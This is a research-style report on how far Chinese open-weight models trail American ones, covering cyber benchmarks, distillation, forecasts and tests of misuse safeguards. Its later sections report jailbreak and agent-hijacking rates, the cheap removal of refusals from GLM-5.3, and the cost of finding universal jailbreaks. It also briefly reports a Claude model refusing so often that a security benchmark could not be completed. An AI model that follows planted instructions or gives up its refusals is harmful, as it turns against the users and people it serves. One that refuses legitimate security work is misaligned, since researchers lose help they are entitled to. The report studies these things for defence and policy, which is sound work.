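One was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, first for crashing the program, then for reading and altering its memory, and finally for running code of its choice. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage.

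In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders or security software, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately planted route to the target.

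Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their external filters off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. UK AISI and CAISI did not give the lag in months. They warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it was based only on ExploitBench.

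### GLM-5.3 and the spring 2026 jump

AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated a lag of around four months. A month later, Barry estimated the lag at six to seven months.

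The disagreement of two to three months matters because the two American models made their jump in April. Counting back four months from GLM-5.3's launch leads to that month, while counting back six to seven months leads to January or February, before the jump.

The ExploitBench scores support the shorter lag estimate. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Because two organisations ran these tests, differences of a few points could come from the setup, and CAISI alone published both 21.4% and 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 also performed close to Mythos in Anthropic's own exploit tests. If these results hold up, the 143-day preparation window after Mythos Preview is a fair estimate for building attacks as well as for finding flaws. By then, however, GLM-5.3 was well behind newer American models such as Mythos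 5.

KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

The table gives the main estimates. The two CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 come from counting between release dates.

| Model | What the tests covered | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | CAISI | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | AISI | 5 |
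| GLM-5.2 | General ability | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | AISI | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | CAISI, in The Straits Times | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Barry | 6–7 |
| Open models, early 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | Lyptus, in The Decoder | 5.7 |
| Open models since January 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 on average |

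### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from the choice of tasks. V4 Pro was five months behind on short cyber tasks, about eight months behind across five subjects, and more than seven months behind on the simulated network. Weaknesses that hardly show in a short exercise can make an agent fail a long attack, because it may never recover from a small early mistake.

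Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or train it on data that happens to contain the answers. DeepSeek's figures implied a lag of two months, while CAISI found a lag of eight. The Straits Times reported that the testing firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproducing code from memory despite instructions not to. Private tests such as PortBench reduce the problem, but nobody outside CAISI can check them.

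Tests can also underestimate a model if testers fail to get its best performance, a problem called weak elicitation. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%. The amount of computation matters even more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

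Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts would help only with tasks V4 Pro sometimes completes.

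Average scores can understate what an attacker could achieve through repeated attempts. Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps on average than the leading models, but it finished the attack in one of ten runs. If that is its true success rate and the runs are independent, an attacker would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two runs for a model that succeeds seven times in ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders.

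Finally, the measured lag depends on which releases are counted. CAISI's eight-month figure compares publicly released models, so the American lead is longer if companies are holding back stronger ones. If the concern is people running private copies, the lag lasts until the weights are released.

### Conflicting signs in autumn 2026

On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the American lead had shrunk to a record low. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. He compared scores on LiveBench, a general test on which DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A gap in score does not convert directly into time, because the last few tasks on a test tend to be the hardest, and gaining a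 couple of points there can take months.

By late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In August the best Chinese models had been only three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than Kimi K3 had in August, so the scale had clearly changed, and these two readings can't show how much of the wider gap is real.

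Tom's Hardware also suggested that the lag could grow to nine months if Chinese developers find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

### What a lag of months means for risk

Based on these measurements, defenders can reasonably plan on having four to seven months to prepare for cyberattacks. Cautious defenders should plan on four, because the tests tend to understate what open models can do with more effort and money.

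The same numbers are little evidence that a trailing model is harmless. A developer can stay six months behind for years while its models go from useless to dangerous. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models when it took over a simulated company network. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which was also months behind, turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 in computing costs.

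A cyber lag does not apply to biology either. AISI warns against using its results to infer other capabilities. GLM-5.2 came close to the American leaders on written science questions, scoring 91.4% against 92.9% for Mythos Preview on one graduate-level test, but such questions do not measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The lead American companies believe they have may matter more to the racing argument than the lead tests measure. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and none had a clear answer. If no lead feels safe, a more accurate measurement will not make American developers more careful.

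## Forecasts of a Chinese developer taking the lead

Chinese developers were four to eight months behind in most tests of 2026. To take the lead, one of them would have to improve faster than the leader for long enough to close that gap. Kimi K3 ranked first on a coding leaderboard in July, but that was a lead in only one skill. Leading overall would mean having the most capable model across most skills for more than a few weeks.

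### Computing power and chips

Developers first pretrain a model to give it basic abilities, then post-train it to improve its performance on particular tasks. Pretraining a flagship model needs an enormous amount of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing rented computing power abroad would mainly hurt the large pretraining runs.

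Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, and the rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. These accounts come from anonymous sources. Moonshot may keep some access, because American officials will review licence requests case by case and the company is trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

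Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion calculations per second) in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers 50 petaflops when running models. A developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, and China has plenty of electricity to power them. But Qian notes that China is short of advanced chips and memory, so extra electricity doesn't remove the main constraint.

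There are signs that Chinese developers are making progress in replacing Nvidia hardware. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Z.ai told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that it serves GLM-5.3-Flash to users entirely on Chinese chips (*Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*). However, serving a model is easier than training one. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA he expects 2027 to show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

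More computing power would do the most to help a Chinese developer overtake, and it is also what Chinese developers lack most. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese executives estimated that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's. Domestic chips will probably help Chinese companies keep up for the next year or two, and could support a lead later if production and reliability improve a great deal.

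### Does distillation set a ceiling?

Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly training their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Z.ai in June and July. Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to every request, then trained Qwen models on the results. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September.

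Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its counts of exchanges don't measure how much those exchanges improved any model.

Some people think distillation can never take a follower past the leader, because a student model trained to imitate a stronger teacher model has nothing left to learn from once it matches the teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Kimi K3 fits this view fairly well, since it did well on general tests but badly at building software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters kept advanced hacking answers out of whatever Moonshot may have copied. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

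GLM-5.3 is a better test. In its model card, Z.ai attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on an unchanged base model. Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The checker rewards any program that works, even one a teacher model would not have written, so the student can surpass any teacher it once copied.

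Anthropic says Z.ai extracted reasoning from Opus 4.8 to train GLM models. If distillation set a ceiling, GLM-5.3 should not beat Opus 4.8. The model card gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work in a computer terminal) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
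| Toolathlon Verified (use of software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, in rating points) | 1,508 | 1,769 | 1,588 | 1,743 |

GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8, its alleged source, on four of the five benchmarks. Scores that a developer reports for its own model deserve some suspicion, but Artificial Analysis measured the GDPval results, in which GLM-5.3 scored well above Opus 4.8.

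An earlier case relies on private tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) gave models ten real vulnerabilities to find and exploit, including one that allowed someone to take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled GLM 5.1. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the vulnerabilities weren't public, so the models could not have memorised them.

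These results don't rule out that Z.ai relied on distillation. Developers use distilled answers in post-training, so Z.ai's claim that every gain came from post-training is compatible with heavy distillation. Nathan Lambert, in *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026), argues that distillation was not the major factor, because a developer can't copy practice environments, or the systems for running them at scale, from a rival's answers. But one of The Business Times' sources said that better American safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. Distillation probably still saves Z.ai a good deal of time.

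Distillation therefore doesn't strictly limit a follower to the level of the model it copies, but surpassing that model is easier than taking the lead. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had stronger models than Opus 4.8. Lebovic likewise found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM 5.1. To go further, a follower must do more reinforcement learning of its own, which takes computing power. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Distillation helps a follower keep up at low cost, but it can't supply the extra computing needed to pull ahead, and a developer that did take the lead would have no stronger model to copy.

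### Talent, stolen weights and automated research

Talented researchers can overtake a leader if they find better methods, and Lambert thinks Z.ai uses its computing power far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. But the movement of researchers still favours America. According to Qian, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay researchers roughly an eighth as much as American labs do and give them less computing power for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

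Gul makes a good case that China's strength lies in the number of companies with capable teams. If one falls behind, others can continue, and each gives China another chance at a breakthrough. But these companies must split a scarce supply of chips, which makes it harder for any one of them to take the overall lead.

A developer that stole a leading model's weights would immediately match that model, including any abilities the owner had kept from the public. It would fall behind again unless it could improve the model as fast as the owner. It could take the lead only if it had the computing power and skill to improve the model faster, or if the owner stopped. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China steals an American company's weights but still trails because it has less computing power.

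AI that speeds up AI research would probably help the leader first. Suppose two developers each make one unit of progress a month and the leader is six units ahead. The leader then builds a model that doubles its research speed, and the follower builds an equally useful one when it reaches the same level six months later. By then the leader has moved 12 units and the follower six, so the gap has grown to 12 units. The follower is still six months behind, but at two units a month that lag amounts to twice as much capability.

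The follower could overtake only if it gained more from automation than the leader did. Lambert suggests this could happen if automated improvement depends on user data, since companies that release models sooner would then benefit sooner. The Korea Times reports Qian's view that many Westerners underestimate Chinese progress on self-improving AI because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Neither point shows that Chinese developers are ahead, and research automation also needs plenty of computing power.

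### Published forecasts

In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. If the chance were the same each year, a 20% chance would be about 7% a year over three years or 4% a year over five. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening.

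All three spoke before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap on several tests, and before the new limits on overseas computing. The narrower gap raises the chance of a Chinese developer taking the lead, while the limits lower it. Chan, speaking in December 2026, expected the gap to widen in the near term but gave no probability.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, but it also gives no probability. Topping a leaderboard is much easier than taking an overall lead, because a Chinese model could rank first while better American models are still unreleased. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

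There appears to be no published probability of an overall Chinese lead by a given date from a forecasting platform, a survey of experts or the AI Futures Project. Forecasters have addressed a related question on Metaculus, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024). In October 2024, 27 forecasters gave a 71% chance that a Chinese frontier model would be trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, assuming a Chinese firm trained any frontier model by then. This forecast does not estimate the chance of a Chinese lead.

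Lin's estimate is one informed person's guess, but Chinese developers' limited computing power gives good reason to think it is roughly right. A lasting Chinese lead in 2027 looks unlikely, though Chinese developers have already led briefly in particular skills and will probably do so again.

### What a Chinese lead would change

If a Chinese company with no frontier safety policy and little published testing built the world's most capable model and released its weights, it would concern both people who worry most about the leading developer and people who worry most about the spread of AI capabilities. Defenders would not have been able to learn about the model's new abilities from an earlier American one.

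If the company held back the weights for only two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, defenders would have that long to prepare instead of several months, unless it gave them earlier access. Z.ai did some work of this kind with more than ten security teams, finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and starting to report them to China's national vulnerability databases, according to Yicai's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026). Patches can help users everywhere, but only after the software's makers learn of the flaws and fix them.

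A leading company might stop releasing its weights, though. Open release helps a follower win users from better-known rivals, but a leader can charge for access to capabilities nobody else offers. Alibaba has already kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. Yicai reports that average Chinese prices for model access rose from about 12.2 yuan per million output tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, so Chinese companies increasingly have revenue to protect.

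Chinese developers may also have reasons to keep their models open. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that open models make it cheap to deploy AI in Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and that this deployment produces useful real-world data. The Chinese government might want to keep that benefit even if a company wanted to close its best model.

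The government could also take control of a leading model. In February 2026, the prediction market *Which AI 2027 predictions* gave a 9% chance that the Communist Party would nationalise AI research, as happens in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A Chinese lead would presumably make this more likely. State control could prevent an open release and improve protection against theft, but it could also lead to military use and leave outsiders knowing even less about the model's dangers.

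Finally, a company might become more careful as its models become more dangerous. Z.ai's behaviour with GLM-5.3 is some evidence for this. Before releasing the weights, it planned to let selected security partners test the model, and it monitored requests on its own service. But it published the weights soon afterwards. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese company found a serious danger and kept the weights private until it had a solution.

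### An American slowdown as a route to the lead

A Chinese developer could also take the lead because American companies slowed down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the American lead limits how much they can safely slow down. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further, arguing from Kimi K3's success that America must not slow AI development with excessive regulation.

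How soon a follower draws level depends on whether it can keep its own pace. If the lead equals six months of normal progress, the time needed is six months divided by the difference between the two speeds, where normal speed is 1:

| American progress | Chinese pace unchanged | Chinese pace falls by a quarter | Chinese pace falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
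| Continues at half speed | 12 months | 24 months | Never |

During a pause, Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distil and fewer American advances to learn from. It would not stop, because a company can gain a lot from further training on a model it already has, as GLM-5.3 shows. Export controls would still apply, and Qian doesn't expect China's electricity or researchers to matter much during the pause.

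A short American pause therefore would not necessarily give China the lead, but a complete halt of a year or more probably would if China did not slow down too. If American companies delayed releases but kept training, a Chinese model might become the best one available to the public while the American lead in unreleased models grew. If they stopped training their strongest models, their lead would shrink.

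## Tests of misuse safeguards in Chinese open models

People can already download Chinese models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, so misuse is a risk even if no Chinese developer ever takes the lead. Between September 2025 and September 2026, US government testers, two safety non-profits and Anthropic examined how readily such models help with harmful requests.

Discussions of these tests often don't distinguish how well the models refuse harmful requests from how long those refusals last once people have the weights.

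### DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, the R1-0528 update, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The testers sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of them, and the American models answered 8%. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models for detailed help with things like phishing and malware.

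CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which NIST defines as planting malicious instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it act against its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to pass on a user's two-factor codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

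CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's service. They show how the model behaves for someone who downloads it.

The American government has a stake in this comparison. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is reason for caution about which tests CAISI chose and how it presented them. But a slanted choice of questions would not easily explain a difference as large as 94% versus 8%, and anyone can run a similar test on the same weights.

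### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, so the main evidence comes from CAISI, which tested the model in July 2026. In one test, CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. This looks much better than DeepSeek's result from the previous year, although the two tests may have used different questions and jailbreaks.

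The model's safeguards did worse when it had to build attacks step by step. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive cyber tasks unless the request is openly malicious.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The graders didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answered, not how useful its answers would be.

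CAISI tested the American models with the filters that public users face, and the Chinese models without added filters, as people would run them at home. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each model, but less fair as a comparison of how well the developers train their models to refuse, because some of the American advantage may come from the filters.

GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, where none of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for longer than other open models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these results if it wanted only to discredit Chinese models, which makes its unfavourable findings more credible.

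SaferAI's results were worse, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). The results probably differ from those on CAISI's 30 requests because SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, included no stated criminal purpose. That makes the complete lack of refusals somewhat less damning, since an honest security researcher might set the same cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the model, and those refusals would have hindered an honest researcher too.

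According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this problem by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software. Z.ai can do the same on its own service, but it can't check who is using a downloaded copy, so it has to choose one level of refusal for everyone who downloads the model.

According to The Next Web, SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7, so its cyber comparison with that model must depend on other results.

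### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their tests of GLM-5.3. They first checked whether the model had abilities that needed safeguards. On ExploitBench, it built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%) (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be chance.

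Another internal Anthropic benchmark requires the model to take control of a running program. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

The team's own researchers then worked with the model. In one experiment, a researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day guiding GLM-5.3, which found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and at a cost of $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Because the people involved were security specialists, these experiments show how much time an expert can save but don't test what a beginner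 could do.

According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. Two simple techniques that left the model unaltered got it to comply with harmful requests 64% and 92% of the time. A copy with weakened refusals complied 100% of the time. ITmedia warns that these figures come from different conditions, so the 100% does not mean that the standard model's safeguards always fail. In Anthropic's tests, the attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

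Anthropic spent about $4,400 on roughly 2,200 hours of AI chip time to make the altered copy of GLM-5.3. The team had never removed a model's refusals before, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, and on a third set it ended at 12%. The altered copy did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few per cent on some cyber tests. Several other developers published their own altered copies within days of GLM-5.3's launch, so most people who want one don't need the money or skill to make it.

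Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose cheap open models threaten that business. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, adds that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing, that altered open models are common, and that running one of this size takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic also chose the attacks and knows its own defences well, so its test of Claude was hardly neutral. Its data don't fully support its statement that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", since the unaltered model refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in two of the sets.

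The main findings about GLM-5.3 are still credible. CAISI's separate assessment found broadly similar cyber ability, and anyone with enough computing power can check the other findings because the weights are public. The altered copies from unconnected developers already confirm that people can remove the refusals. Anthropic's interests give more reason to doubt its policy advice than its measurements.

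### Which safety choices matter for open weights

Z.ai could almost certainly train its models to refuse more reliably. Xander Davies of UK AISI found that a model's ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. Some models that testers had broken in ten minutes took seven hours to break six months later. Davies attributes such improvements to engineering effort in *State of Jailbreaks*.

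How much that effort would achieve for an open model depends on how many people use altered copies. Suppose 100 people want harmful help from GLM-5.3, that an altered copy always gives it, and that the ordinary one gives it 64% of the time, as in the milder of Anthropic's tests. Suppose also that much better training would cut the 64% to 5%.

| People using an altered copy | People who get help now | People who get help after better training |
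|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 5 |
| 60 | 86 | 62 |
| 80 | 93 | 81 |

Better refusals would stop nearly everyone if nobody altered the model. If 80 people used altered copies, better refusals would stop only about one in eight of those who now get help. The people most able to cause a catastrophe are probably the most likely to use an altered copy, because they have the skill, money and patience to do so. Better refusals would therefore mainly stop impulsive or unskilled people, which is still useful, especially on Z.ai's own service.

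If a developer made refusals harder to remove, raising the cost from $4,400 to $440,000, few individuals could afford to remove them. But one person or company would only have to remove them once and share the modified model. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

Before releasing an open model, a developer should therefore ask what someone could do with a copy that never refuses. Weak refusals are a minor problem for catastrophic risk if that copy couldn't do anything very dangerous, but good refusals don't make the release safe if it could help kill a large number of people. The choices that matter most are what to train the model to do, whether to release the weights, and when.

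Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes practice cyber tasks used to train GLM-5.3. Z.ai could have left these tasks out. The model would probably have been worse at finding flaws, for defenders as well as attackers, though it might have gained some of that skill anyway from learning to program. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which may work better for biology than for cybersecurity.

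Z.ai could also have kept the weights private and offered GLM-5.3 only as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict access to their most capable cyber models, while Z.ai's programme for selected security partners no longer limited who could use the model once Z.ai published the weights.

Z.ai said it would use the two-week delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. But Anthropic could spend $4,400 to undo most of whatever changes Z.ai made to the model's refusals during that time. The delay was more useful for giving defenders time to fix flaws.

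A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will have a model as strong as Mythos 5 running on their desk, and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private companies' systems instead of demanding strong guardrails. The argument is good when applied to refusals in open models. It is weaker against delaying a release, because securing systems takes time and a six-month delay gives everyone six more months to do it.

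Some safeguards last in open weights because the person running the model wants to keep them. Nobody wants an attacker to hijack their agent, so GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking stays useful after download. Other people can also make an open model safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of DeepSeek's R1 that they say blocks nearly all common threats. In July 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web. A hospital or bank can use such tools to protect its customers and staff, but they don't stop criminals, who will run models without them.

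### Closed models can fail too

Defenders of open models reply that attackers also jailbreak closed ones. The best evidence comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for which the non-profit FAR.AI tested four closed American models under the same conditions. FAR.AI sent them several hundred thousand prompts and looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber or chemical weapons. It then estimated how much it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find one.

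| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $24 for cyber, $58 for one that worked in every field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI doesn't consider the last two models secure. It held some attacks back and based its figures on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Davies says his team has jailbroken every leading model it has tested.

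The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the type of attack. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma et al., 2026) found that every model it tested under attack was highly vulnerable. In the worst case, safety rates fell below 6% for American and Chinese models alike. In CAISI's 2025 test, which used a common jailbreak, the American models held up far better than the Chinese ones. The American lead in safeguards thus seems large against ordinary attackers and smaller against very persistent ones.

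This reply has some merit. Breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost $58, far less than the $4,400 Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3, and an attacker who can get what they need from Grok has less use for a Chinese model. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with Claude therefore exaggerates how much its release added to the risk. The Grok result also shows that American or closed models don't necessarily have good safeguards.

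But safeguard failures last longer in open models than in closed ones. Google and xAI can fix their models for every user at once, and FAR.AI says known defences exist for every weakness it found. FAR.AI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards brittle, and its *Security Stress Test* warns that nobody can patch the copies people already have. An attacker using Grok needs a new jailbreak whenever xAI fixes the old one, whereas an altered copy of GLM-5.3 will work as long as someone has the hardware to run it. Davies found open models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and that figure doesn't cover altered weights.

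### Western open models share the weakness

People can remove the refusals from an American or European open model in the same way. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. If gpt-oss refuses more reliably than DeepSeek's models, that limits misuse only by people who run it unaltered. Alarm about Chinese open models in particular is partly misplaced, because any equally capable open model raises the same worries.

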